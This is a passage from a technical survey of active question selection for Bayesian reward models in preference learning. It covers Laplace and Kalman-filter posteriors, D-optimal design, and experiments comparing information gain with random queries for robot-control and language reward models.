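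where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A distribution whose negative logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior has mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. In directions where the loss rises steeply, the samples stay close to θ̂. In flat directions they spread out as far as the prior allows.

For Bradley-Terry answers with β = 1, one answer contributes

$$H_i = p(1-p)\,g\,g^{\top} + (p - y)\,\nabla^2 \Delta$$

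to this matrix. Here Δ is the difference between the two predicted returns, g is its gradient with respect to the parameters, p is the predicted probability of "A", and y is 1 if the person picked A and 0 otherwise. The second term depends on how the network itself curves, and it can be negative. If it is large enough, H is not a valid inverse covariance, because it implies a negative variance in some direction.

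Averaging over the answers that the model predicts solves this problem. The average of y is p, so the second term disappears. The first term, p(1 − p)ggᵀ, is the Fisher information, which is never negative in any direction. With a linear reward, the second term is zero even without averaging.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) lists two other obstacles for a whole language model: the Hessian is too large to store, and computing it takes a full pass over a dataset that grows with every answer. Zhou and Biyik can compute the full curvature because their network is small, but they first retrain the network on all the answers each time.

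Even with the full curvature, the Gaussian may be a poor fit. Zhou and Biyik use a prior precision of 1,000, which gives each weight a prior standard deviation of about 0.03. Since 68 answers can constrain at most 68 directions, the samples vary by about this much in each of more than 5,300 others, which puts them a distance of about 2.3 from the trained solution. The quadratic approximation assumes that moving any distance in those directions leaves the fit to the answers unchanged. But a real network's outputs are not linear in its weights, so a sample that far away may fail to predict answers that the trained network gets right.

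Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, warn that the Gaussian approximation to the posterior can be arbitrarily bad. They point out that active learning often has too little data for the theorem usually used to justify the approximation, which says that a posterior concentrates around its peak once there is enough data. They also note that networks with many parameters have posteriors with several peaks.

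### Sampling only the last layer

The last layer of most reward models computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. If the program fixes all the earlier layers, those outputs serve as features, and the reward is linear in the remaining weights, as it was for the simulated cars. Here the network has learned the features instead of a designer choosing them. The posterior over the weights again has a single peak. In Zhou and Biyik's network, the last layer has 64 weights and an offset that cancels in every comparison.

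Cercola and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to the last layer of a reward model based on a small language model. That layer has about 512 parameters, so the Hessian has about 262,000 entries and takes up a megabyte. The program can compute this matrix exactly after each round of training.

The alternative is to sample the last-layer weights with a Markov chain. Daniel Brown and colleagues did this in 2020 with Bayesian REX, a method for learning rewards from preferences over demonstrations. Each proposal takes little computation because the program runs the network on each clip only once and stores the summed features. With 64 weights and 68 answers, evaluating the posterior then takes about 4,400 multiplications and 68 exponentials. Zhou and Biyik use a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets its path lengths automatically, and they keep 100 weight settings from each run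 as samples.

A Gaussian in the last layer can still be slow to update. Its Hessian is a sum of terms p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where x is the difference between the two options' features. The probabilities p change with the weights, so the program has to recompute every term after each answer. To avoid this, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work by Nirjhar Das and colleagues and leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so that each new answer adds a fixed term. This overstates the information in every answer. The factor is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and 0.0099 when it is 0.99, so leaving it out gives those answers 4 and about 100 times their proper weight, respectively. The program becomes too confident, especially about comparisons whose answers were obvious.

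Methods restricted to the last layer also miss any uncertainty about the features. In the earlier example, where the slower car always kept further away from other cars, the network may have combined low speed and long distance into one feature for calm driving. A fast car on an empty road and a slow car close behind another could then get the same value for this feature. If their other features also match, x is zero, and every setting of the last-layer weights predicts 0.5. Asking the person to compare these two cars would reveal whether they care about speed or distance, but the program attributes all uncertainty about the answer to noise and gives the question a score of zero.

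### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, models uncertainty along 200 directions in parameter space. These directions involve parameters in all the layers, so the samples can differ in their features as well as their last-layer weights. The method uses an extended Kalman filter, which tracks a hidden quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the network's parameters, and each answer is a measurement.

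1. **Warm-up.** The program trains one network on the eight initial answers with 420 steps of stochastic gradient descent, each using a single answer. The final parameters are θ\*.
2. **Subspace.** It discards the first 20 settings of the parameters from this training run and keeps every second one of the rest, which leaves 200. A singular value decomposition turns these settings into 200 perpendicular directions, which form the columns of a matrix A. Every network that the method can represent has parameters θ = Az + θ\*, where z is a list of 200 numbers.
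3. **Starting belief.** The program represents its uncertainty about z as a Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance of 0.07 in every direction.
4. **Choice of question.** It draws 100 values of z, converts each into a full network with the formula for θ, runs the networks on the clips, and computes the expected information gain as usual.
5. **Update.** After the answer, the filter changes the mean and covariance of the Gaussian, and the program returns to step 4.

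The covariance matrix has 40,000 entries instead of 29 million, but the program also has to store A, which has about 1.1 million entries for this network. With 2 million parameters and 200 directions, A would have 400 million entries, or 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. That is large, but only one ten-thousandth of the size of the full covariance matrix.

The subspace contains every direction that the 200 settings span, since they cannot span more than 200. But it comes from one training run on eight answers, and A never changes afterwards. If settings that fit later answers better lie outside the subspace, the filter cannot reach them. The training algorithm also matters. Zhou and Biyik got poor results with Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and suggest that its path varies too little.

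The program can also fill A with random directions, which requires no initial answers. On average, 200 random directions capture 3.7% of the squared length of a return difference's gradient over all 5,377 parameters. Random samples in the subspace can therefore change almost any prediction, but much less than equally wide samples of all the parameters would. More directions capture more of the gradient, which fits Zhou and Biyik's finding that random directions catch up with the trained ones as the subspace grows.

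### One update, step by step

A Kalman filter is exact if each measurement is a linear function of the hidden quantity plus Gaussian noise. The probability of an answer is a curved function of the parameters, so the extended version replaces the curve with its tangent at the current mean. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the belief, p̂ the probability of "A" that the network at the mean predicts, and g the gradient of the return difference. The filter first adds a little uncertainty, then processes the answer:

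$$
\begin{aligned}
\Sigma^- &= \Sigma + U \\
h &= \hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,A^{\top} g \\
c &= h^{\top}\Sigma^- h + v \\
k &= \Sigma^- h \,/\, c \\
\mu_{\text{new}} &= \mu + k\,(y - \hat p) \\
\Sigma_{\text{new}} &= \Sigma^- - c\,k\,k^{\top}
\end{aligned}
$$

The vector h describes how much the predicted probability changes when z moves in each direction. The number c is the predicted variance of the answer, which comes from uncertainty about z and from noise of variance v. The gain k sets how far the mean moves for a given prediction error, y − p̂. Zhou and Biyik write the answer as a pair of numbers, one for each option, but a single number is enough to show how the update works.

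Suppose there is only one direction, with mean 0 and variance 1, and U is negligible. The return difference changes by 2 for each unit of z, the predicted probability is 0.5, and v is 0.07. The person picks A.

- The slope is h = 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5.
- The expected variance is c = 0.5² × 1 + 0.07 = 0.32.
- The gain is k = 0.5 / 0.32 = 1.56.
- The mean moves from 0 to 1.56 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.78.
- The variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.32 × 1.56² = 0.22.

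The program can then discard this answer, because the filter stores its effect in μ and Σ. Each update requires computing the network's gradient for two clips, then using about a million multiplications to project it onto the subspace.

### What the Gaussian noise changes

The exact posterior in this example has a mean of 0.61 and a variance of 0.63. The filter is far too confident, since it removes 78% of the variance while the exact update removes 37%. Most of the error comes from v, which the filter always sets to 0.07. An answer that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the predicted probability p is 0.5. Setting v to 0.25 gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, which are closer to the exact values.

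Zhou and Biyik explain v = 0.07 as an allowance for mistaken answers that shifts the predicted probability by roughly 0.07. But v is a variance, so its standard deviation is 0.26. The filter takes more information from an answer than the answer contains under the Bradley-Terry model when the prediction is between 8% and 92%, and less outside that range.

Surprising answers cause the opposite problem, because the filter updates too little. Suppose the mean is 2.3, so the filter predicts "A" with probability 0.99, and the variance is still 1. If the person picks B, exact inference lowers the mean by 1.5, but the filter lowers it by only 0.28 because the tangent to the probability curve is almost flat at 2.3. When a question has one very likely answer, much of its information comes from the rare cases where the person gives the other one.

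To reduce such errors, Zhou and Biyik recompute the tangent around the new mean and repeat the update, five times for each answer. In the first example, repeating the standard version of this correction until the result stops changing gives a mean of 0.76 and a variance of 0.45, which is still smaller than the variance of the exact posterior. If the variance shrinks too quickly, the scores of related questions also fall too quickly, so the program may stop asking about something it has not yet learned.

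The designer must also choose three noise settings, and Zhou and Biyik report that the method is sensitive to all of them. A wide starting belief with a small v makes the filter overfit, so its predictions improve for a few questions and then steadily get worse. With a narrow starting belief and a large v, the filter learns almost nothing. The third setting, U, adds a variance of 0.0001 in each direction after every answer. Much larger values prevented learning, while tiny ones caused numerical errors. Checking these settings requires more answers from the person.

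Finally, the filter's distribution has only one peak, because every sample comes from a Gaussian in a subspace through a single trained solution. If speed and distance each explain the answers, a wide enough Gaussian might include some networks of both kinds, but it cannot give both kinds high probability and the networks between them low probability. Zhou and Biyik suggest particle filters, which represent a belief by many weighted samples, as a possible replacement, but expect them to be slower.

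### Scoring a question without samples

Once the program has a Gaussian belief, it can also score questions with a formula. Let S be the covariance of the last-layer weights. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. Kirsch and Gal use this fact to approximate several measures of information. An answer to a question with feature difference x adds the Fisher information p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the inverse covariance. By a standard identity, this multiplies the determinant of the inverse covariance by 1 + p(1 − p)xᵀSx. The drop in entropy is then

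$$\text{EIG}(Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\big(1 + p(1-p)\,x^{\top} S\,x\big)$$

The term xᵀSx is the variance of the return difference under the belief, so the formula multiplies model uncertainty by the variance of the answer. A question with identical options has x = 0, so it scores zero. PreferenceEKF could use the same formula with Σ in place of S and the projected gradient Aᵀg in place of x.

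When xᵀSx is small, the formula agrees with the approximation based on the variance of the predicted probabilities. It becomes too high as the uncertainty grows, because it assumes that p(1 − p) is the same for every plausible reward. But p(1 − p) is close to zero under a reward that predicts a large difference, because the answer is then nearly certain and gives little information about the size of the difference.

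*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* replaced the entropy curve with a bell curve to get a formula for Gaussian processes. *Feedback Coding for Active Learning* (2021) adapts that formula to logistic answers, the kind the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The following scores, in bits, are for questions with an average return difference of zero:

| Variance of the return difference | Half-logarithm formula | Bell-curve formula | Exact |
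|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The half-logarithm formula gives more than 1 bit in the last two rows, which is impossible for a question with two answers. The bell-curve formula stays close to the exact value.

Neither formula is necessarily much faster than sampling. With 64 features, computing xᵀSx takes about 4,000 multiplications per question, while 100 samples with stored returns need only 100 predicted probabilities. But the formulas have no sampling error, so random noise cannot give a mediocre question the highest score in a large pool. They can still be wrong if the Gaussian is a poor approximation.

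### D-optimal design

The half-logarithm formula leads to D-optimality, a criterion that statisticians used long before neural reward models. A set of measurements is D-optimal if it maximises the determinant (hence the D) of the Fisher information. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies the criterion to language models and notes that this determinant is inversely proportional to the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region that probably contains the true parameters.

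Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the criterion to the last layer of a reward model. Their version for a batch of questions, with the information from earlier answers and the prior included, chooses the batch that maximises

$$\det\Big(S^{-1} + \sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b(1-p_b)\,x_b x_b^{\top}\Big)$$

where S is the covariance before the batch. Half the logarithm of this determinant, relative to its value without the batch, is the Gaussian estimate of the batch's information gain. Maximising the determinant therefore selects the same batch as maximising that estimate.

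The determinant accounts for overlap between questions. If two questions each have a variance of 4 and a predicted probability of 0.5, the formula gives them 1 bit together when they test unrelated directions and 0.79 bits when they are identical. The program does not have to list the 2^B combinations of answers, and the score is not capped at log₂ M bits because the formula uses no samples. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) found that selecting by mutual information was sometimes more accurate than D-optimal selection, but took 100 to 1,000 times as long.

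Shen and colleagues describe a good comparison as one with a large difference in features and an uncertain answer. They compare a question with a predictable answer to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either. The two aims conflict, because options with very different features often have very different rewards. For a single feature with a weight of 1, the information is x²p(1 − p), where x is the difference in the feature and p is the predicted probability. It is highest when x is 2.4 and p is 92%. Entropy sampling would choose a question where p is 50%, which gives no information because x is then zero.

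The best x depends on the weight, which is what the program is trying to learn. If the weight is 2 instead of 1, the best x is 1.2. Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is best for one assumed value of the weight. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) studies such designs for comparisons between a fixed set of items. Shen and colleagues use the current model's predictions for p, so early questions depend on a rough estimate.

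A simpler criterion drops p(1 − p) and maximises the determinant of the feature differences alone. It needs no predictions, but it can fill a batch with comparisons whose answers are obvious. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that such designs, which treat the answer as a linear measurement, are not guaranteed to be optimal.

Finding the best batch is still a hard search problem. Shen and colleagues avoid the search by starting from the determinant for the entire pool and computing, for each question, how much it would fall if that question counted slightly less. They choose the questions with the largest effect. This effect is proportional to p(1 − p)xᵀS_pool x, where S_pool is the covariance that would remain if the person answered every question in the pool. They compute all the effects in one pass, but two near-duplicate questions have almost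 the same effect, so both can still end up in the batch.

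## Does information gain beat random questions for neural reward models in control tasks?

In experiments with neural reward models, choosing the questions instead of asking random ones has sometimes made the model learn faster, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made the results worse. Most of the evidence comes from control tasks, in which a program learns to move a simulated robot or a character in a game, and nearly all the answers come from simulated people.

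### Disagreement in 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the answers. To choose questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. They called this "a crude approximation" and wrote that questions should ideally be chosen by the expected value of information, which they left to future work.

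"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared choosing questions by disagreement among reward models with choosing them at random, using simulated people who never made mistakes. It ran each robotics task five times with 700 answers and each Atari game three times with 5,500, and measured the true reward the trained agent earned. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random.

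Three models may be too few for this purpose. Shin and colleagues describe the 2017 score as the variance of the models' votes. Three votes are either unanimous or split two to one, so the score has only two possible values and cannot rank the split pairs.

The timing of the questions had a clearer effect than how they were chosen. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, because the player later behaved in ways that no question had covered. In Pong, for example, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

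### Looking for the fault

Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, tried to explain these mixed results. The thesis lists seven possible faults and tests them one at a time. It computes expected information gain, which it calls BALD, mainly from an ensemble of five networks. The simulated people again make no mistakes.

The first task was CartPole, in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Over 40 runs, neither information gain nor three other acquisition functions did better than random querying. Clarke then retrained the reward model from scratch after every batch of answers, which helped both random querying and information gain. Asking one question at a time instead of ten also reduced the number of answers information gain needed, as one would expect if batches contain near-duplicates. But even with both changes, no acquisition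 function differed significantly from random querying. Replacing the ensemble with dropout made no significant difference either.

To check whether the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were useful, Clarke added 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 pairs. Random querying then wasted about half its questions on copies and needed more answers. Information gain did about as well as before, so its scores for the copies must have fallen once the program had learned the answer to the copied question. But the scores were still suspect, because they averaged 0.16 in the pool with copies and 0.06 in the ordinary pool. The average should have been lower with the copies, since the program soon had nothing left to learn from most of that pool.

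Clarke concluded that CartPole might be too easy. About 30 answers were enough to solve it, and a network that has seen so few answers estimates its own uncertainty poorly. An easy maze, a grid of 16 cells with one goal, gave the same result, although only in a single run. In that maze, 17% of the clips from a randomly moving player reached the goal.

A harder version of the maze had a lava cell close to the goal. About 1% of the random player's clips now reached the goal, 4% reached the lava and 95% reached neither. Here, choosing questions by information gain took fewer answers than choosing them at random.

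Suppose one clip in 100 reaches the goal, and the program draws 50 candidate pairs and asks about five. The candidates contain 100 clips, so on average one of them reaches the goal, and a good acquisition function can pick it out. Five random pairs would include such a clip only about one time in ten. But if only one clip in 10,000 reached the goal, the candidates would almost never include one, and no acquisition function could help. Clarke therefore expects chosen questions to beat random ones when a task needs many answers and informative clips are uncommon but not too rare.

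This conclusion rests on three runs in one small maze. In the same experiment, an acquisition function called variation ratios did significantly worse than choosing questions by the spread of the models' predicted probabilities. This surprised Clarke but fits the theory. With two possible answers, variation ratios rank questions exactly as entropy sampling does. In this maze, about 90% of random pairs contain two clips that reach neither the goal nor the lava. Once the reward model has learned that such clips are equally good, it gives both answers about the same probability, so entropy sampling ranks these pairs highest.

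### Results that favour disagreement

Entropy sampling did much better two years later in *B-Pref*, a benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021). They simulated people with various weaknesses, such as making random mistakes or paying more attention to the end of a clip, and compared ways of choosing questions for a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. Over ten runs, robots earned more reward when the program chose questions by disagreement or entropy than when it chose at random. Picking questions to cover the pool evenly was no better than choosing at random, and it was slower.

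One of the simulated people could call two clips equally good. With a budget of 2,000 questions, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more of these ties than random querying, yet the robots still earned more reward. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertain questions are informative even when they end in a tie. A tie teaches the reward model something if it has not already learned that the two clips are equally good. In the maze, by contrast, most ties were easy to predict after a few answers.

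Lee and colleagues did not test information gain. They suggest that future work use Bayesian methods to estimate uncertainty, and they note that the effects of design choices vary by task.

Shin and colleagues compared information gain with disagreement. They computed each measure with ensembles and with dropout, and chose the questions from existing recordings of robots, so a program could learn a new task without moving a robot. For example, a simulated robot learned to circle anticlockwise from recordings of short trips between random points, because a person preferred clips that looked like parts of a circle. Disagreement computed from an ensemble outperformed the other approaches, although it is simpler and less principled than information gain.

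Shin and colleagues also found a problem with measuring success by the robot's final behaviour. On many standard collections of recordings, training with every reward set to zero or a constant produced behaviour at least as good as training with the true reward. The quality of the recordings mattered more than the reward. Good and bad ways of choosing questions can look the same on such tasks, so the researchers selected tasks where the reward mattered and built some new ones.

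### The 2026 comparison

Zhou and Biyik ran the most detailed test of information gain for neural reward models. They compared random questions with questions chosen by information gain for each of five ways of approximating the posterior, and measured how well the reward model predicts answers.

The 12 tasks come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour. They include making simulated robots run, hop or walk, twirling a pen with a simulated hand, and moving a ball through a maze. Zhou and Biyik ran each task with 12 random seeds. Each run started with eight answered questions and added 60 more, chosen one at a time from a pool of 150,000.

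The simulated people follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 7, applied to rescaled returns. They pick the worse clip about 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the task. This setup favours information gain, because the program's answer model has the same form as the process that generates the answers.

After each answer, the reward model predicts the answers to 3,000 test questions, and its score is the average log-probability it gives to the correct answers. Zhou and Biyik summarise each run by the normalised area under the curve of these scores, so a method's result depends on how quickly it learns as well as how good its final predictions are.

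### How much did choosing the questions help?

The table shows the improvement from choosing questions by information gain instead of at random. The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether questions chosen by information gain did better. The two middle columns show each method's score relative to PreferenceEKF with questions chosen by information gain. These scores were calculated by subtracting the published differences, so they may be off by about 0.01.

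| Method | Random questions | Chosen questions | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Last-layer sampling | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Ensemble of five | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions by information gain clearly helped the ensemble and last-layer sampling. It probably helped the Laplace approximation too, although the p-value of 0.011 is just above 0.01, the threshold after a standard correction for five tests. With dropout, the chosen questions did slightly worse than random ones.

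Zhou and Biyik conclude that with their own method, PreferenceEKF, questions chosen by information gain performed on par with random ones. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.007, so the true gain on these tasks is probably no more than about 0.03. The data are consistent with a small benefit, but not with one as large as the ensemble's.

Zhou and Biyik's own tests show information gain outperforming random questions for at most three of the five methods. Yet in their comparison of acquisition functions, they write that it did so for all five.

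The method made a bigger difference than how the questions were chosen. With random questions, the best method was ahead of the worst by 0.24, twice the largest gain from choosing questions. Switching from the ensemble to PreferenceEKF and still asking random questions would have gained about 0.04 more than keeping the ensemble and choosing its questions.

### Runtime and the number of samples

PreferenceEKF was also by far the fastest method. It took 12.1 minutes with questions chosen by information gain and 9.9 with random ones. The ensemble took about five times as long, while the Laplace approximation took 355 minutes and last-layer sampling took 780. If each figure covers one session of 60 questions, choosing by information gain added about two seconds per question for PreferenceEKF and about three and a half minutes per question for last-layer sampling.

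PreferenceEKF is faster partly because it does not reprocess old answers. To make the comparison fairer, Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' training to match PreferenceEKF's computation. The ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation then failed to learn. Last-layer sampling still predicted answers well but remained slower than PreferenceEKF.

The main comparison was also uneven because the ensemble had five posterior samples and every other method had 100. Zhou and Biyik therefore reran all the methods with five samples each, using five seeds per task, and PreferenceEKF still predicted the answers best.

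In the test that varied M from 5 to 150, adding networks to the ensemble raised its final score from −0.52 with five to −0.31 with 100, still below PreferenceEKF's range of −0.22 to −0.29. Dropout scored between −0.61 and −0.82, about the same as guessing, since assigning every answer a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69.

### Disagreement and entropy in the same tests

Zhou and Biyik also repeated the main experiment with disagreement and with entropy sampling. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling again predicted answers best, but the questions they chose did no better than random ones. Disagreement did especially badly for PreferenceEKF on two tasks, one with recordings of a person twirling the pen and one with a large maze. Overall, information gain did best, followed by disagreement and then entropy.

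The theory predicts this order when answers contain mistakes, but Shin and colleagues found that disagreement did better. The results may differ because the two studies used different tasks and because Shin and colleagues were mainly interested in the behaviour the robots learned. Another possible reason is that information gain depends on the exact probabilities each network predicts, while disagreement depends only on which option each network rates higher. If the networks are badly overconfident, the probabilities will be misleading, but the networks may still rank the options correctly. Neither study tests this explanation.

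Zhou and Biyik measured whether predicted probabilities matched how often each answer was given, using three runs on one walking task. PreferenceEKF had the lowest average error, and the ensemble with chosen questions did best on a second measure, the Brier score. But accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate estimates of information gain, because a model can correctly predict that the person will choose A 70% of the time and still misestimate how much of the remaining uncertainty is answer noise.

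### Answers from real people

In the experiment most relevant to practice, Zhou and Biyik used answers that a crowd of people had already given to questions about the same 12 tasks, with five seeds per task. No method predicted these answers well, and chosen questions never did better than random ones.

They suggest that the annotators' preferences differed too much for a posterior with a single peak to represent, but they do not test this. Such differences would not explain why the ensemble, which can represent several peaks, did no better.

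There are other possible explanations. The people may have made more mistakes than the simulated ones, or judged clips by things missing from the robot's recorded state. The program also had fewer questions to choose from, because it could ask only about pairs that the crowd had already compared. Separating these explanations would require many answers from a single person, with some questions repeated to measure how often that person's answers change.

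Two smaller experiments tested conditions closer to those of real robots, but neither used people's preferences. In one, Zhou and Biyik used recordings of real robot arms doing three household tasks, such as moving a block into a bowl, and assumed that a person would prefer a successful attempt to a failed one. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling predicted these assumed preferences best.

The other experiment used images from three simulated tasks. The program started with 150 answers and applied PreferenceEKF only to the final layers of a larger image network. The benefit of choosing questions varied by task. Zhou and Biyik call the overall improvement for PreferenceEKF promising, but three tasks and five seeds provide only weak evidence.

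### The robots' final behaviour

To test whether better reward models led to better controllers, Zhou and Biyik used each model to label the recorded behaviour with rewards, then trained a controller on the labelled data, with five seeds per task. All the methods led to similar behaviour, which was as good as the behaviour learned from the true reward or slightly worse.

Dropout did about as well as the other methods here, which is striking because its reward models predicted answers so badly. Either the training needs only a rough idea of the reward, or these tasks hardly depend on the reward. Shin and colleagues had found that many tasks from the same collection hardly depend on it. To check for this, Zhou and Biyik also trained controllers with every reward set to zero. On most tasks these did worse than controllers trained with the true reward, so the reward mattered to some extent. But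 the experiment gives no evidence that needing fewer answers by choosing questions, or PreferenceEKF's better predictions, made the robots behave better.

### Why did the best method gain so little?

PreferenceEKF had the best predictions but gained almost nothing from choosing questions by information gain rather than at random, although one might expect the method with the best posterior to choose the best questions.

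PreferenceEKF may have had little left to learn. Zhou and Biyik observe that its predictions were often much better than those of the other methods even before the 60 questions began. Mistakes in the test answers also limit how high any score can go. If 10% of those answers are wrong, even the true reward would score between −0.14 and −0.33, depending on how the mistakes are spread across the questions. PreferenceEKF's final scores were in that range.

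This explanation fits Clarke's thesis, in which information gain helped only on the harder task. It also fits the pattern across the five methods. Dropout and the Laplace approximation predicted answers badly and gained little or nothing, perhaps because their posteriors were too poor to identify good questions. The ensemble predicted moderately well and gained the most. Last-layer sampling and PreferenceEKF did well with random questions and had less room to improve. Five methods are too few to establish this pattern, and Zhou and Biyik did not test it by making the tasks harder.

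PreferenceEKF may also have chosen poor questions because its filter tends to become overconfident. Random querying does not use the information-gain scores, so overconfidence would not directly affect it. Zhou and Biyik did not check the scores against those from a more careful method of sampling the whole network, so their comparison cannot rule out this explanation.

A shortage of posterior samples is a less likely cause, because the ensemble had only five and gained the most.

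Information gain may also fail to beat random questions for reasons unrelated to neural networks. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulates a person working with a robot and uses Gaussian process and linear reward models. To predict preferences with a 10% error rate, the program needed 958 random questions or 563 chosen by information gain. But this advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew, and at the highest number tested, information gain needed more questions than random querying. The paper's own acquisition function, Boundary Lookahead, needed 413 questions in the main comparison.

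The same simulations show that the result can depend on the test questions. Information gain did worse than random querying on the easiest questions, where one option was much better than the other. A test set with many such questions can hide a real improvement on the difficult ones. Zhou and Biyik report a single average over their 3,000 test questions, so a gain on close comparisons could have gone unnoticed.

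## Does it help for the reward models of language models?

Choosing questions by information gain alone has helped little with language models. In the most direct test, it reduced the number of answers needed on one set of human preferences but not on another. Spreading the questions over different prompts has helped more, and so has comparing replies that may have high or very different rewards, though the evidence for comparing such replies comes from models that stood in for human annotators.

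### What changes with a language model

A reward model for text usually starts from a pretrained language model with billions of parameters. Zhou and Biyik's small network had a covariance matrix of 29 million entries. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Even an ensemble of five complete copies would need 70 gigabytes for its weights, at two bytes per weight, and several times that during training.

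Most teams therefore freeze the pretrained network's weights during training and use its output for each reply as features. A small network on top, called the head, turns these features into a reward. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) uses heads with a few million parameters on language models with 7 to 140 billion, and this fits on a single graphics processor. As with the last-layer methods for robots, the uncertainty estimate then leaves out any uncertainty about the features.

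A question about text consists of a prompt and a pair of replies, and the program can choose either part. Melo and colleagues choose from a fixed pool of prompts, each already paired with two replies. Other teams take the prompts as given and choose which replies to compare. With 100 candidate replies, a single prompt gives 4,950 possible questions.

Answers about text are also noisy. According to Melo and colleagues, two people who judge the same pair of replies typically agree 60% to 75% of the time. If all questions were equally hard, each person would give the more common answer with probability 0.72 to 0.85. The noise in each answer would then be 0.85 to 0.60 bits, so the program could learn at most 0.15 to 0.40 bits from it. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a good acquisition function may be able to find some easier ones.

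Finally, developers collect answers in batches. Several of the experiments described here update the reward model only after every 32 to 200 answers, so a batch can contain many near-duplicate questions.

### Ensembles that share a pretrained network

According to Melo and colleagues, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving were the first to try choosing questions for a language reward model by information gain, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They fine-tuned every layer of each model in an ensemble, using a different random resample of the answers for each one. The questions chosen this way were no better than random ones.

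One likely reason is that the ensemble members were too similar. In the control experiments, each network started from its own random weights in every layer. But reward models fine-tuned from one language model share nearly all their starting weights. Fine-tuning on a modest number of comparisons changes those weights only a little, so the members inherit the same mistakes.

For example, if the pretrained network represents a confident wrong answer and a confident right one almost identically, a question comparing them scores close to zero. The same thing happened with the question about the two cars, which the last-layer methods missed. Pretraining several language models separately would produce more varied ensemble members, but costs far too much.

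Melo and colleagues accept that poor uncertainty estimates are part of the problem, but they also blame the way batches were chosen. Gleave and Irving chose them using a score designed for one question at a time, and methods that score a whole batch jointly take too much computation at this scale.

### Which uncertainty estimates are accurate?

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate a language reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of small heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout in a fine-tuned language model, and a single linear head with a Gaussian posterior. It uses three training datasets, each with 62,000 to 273,000 preferences, and tests the trained models on RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons.

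Each method gives every reply an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two replies do not overlap. Let W be the share of all predictions that are correct, C the share that are both confident and correct, and F the share that are confident and wrong. The methods are ranked by

$$S = \frac{C}{W + 0.2\,(1-W)} - \frac{F}{(1-W) + 0.2\,W}$$

For example, a model with W = 0.80, C = 0.50 and F = 0.05 scores 0.46. Raising F by 0.05 lowers the score to 0.32, while reducing C by 0.05 lowers it only to 0.40. A confident mistake therefore lowers the score more than a confident success raises it.

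The linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. The two methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general-purpose language model, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which also adjust the language model.

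*RewardUQ* suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from a starting model already tuned for rewards. This advice is less helpful to anyone who wants to collect fewer answers, since training the better starting model already took 26 million of them. It is more useful to a developer adapting a general reward model to a new topic or group of users.

The comparison did not involve choosing questions, and good intervals for individual replies do not guarantee good choices, because information gain depends on the uncertainty about the difference between two rewards. Suppose the heads in an ensemble disagree about how much people value long replies. Two replies of the same length then both get wide intervals, but the heads may agree completely about which is better. The program would then learn nothing from the answer, even though the prediction counts as unconfident because the intervals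 overlap.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Melo and colleagues tested information gain with answers from real people. Annotators had already compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, which gave a pool of nearly 93,000 questions on about 14,000 posts. They computed information gain from an ensemble of heads, which they trained from scratch after every batch. They measured success by the average log-probability that the reward model gave to the answers in a test set.

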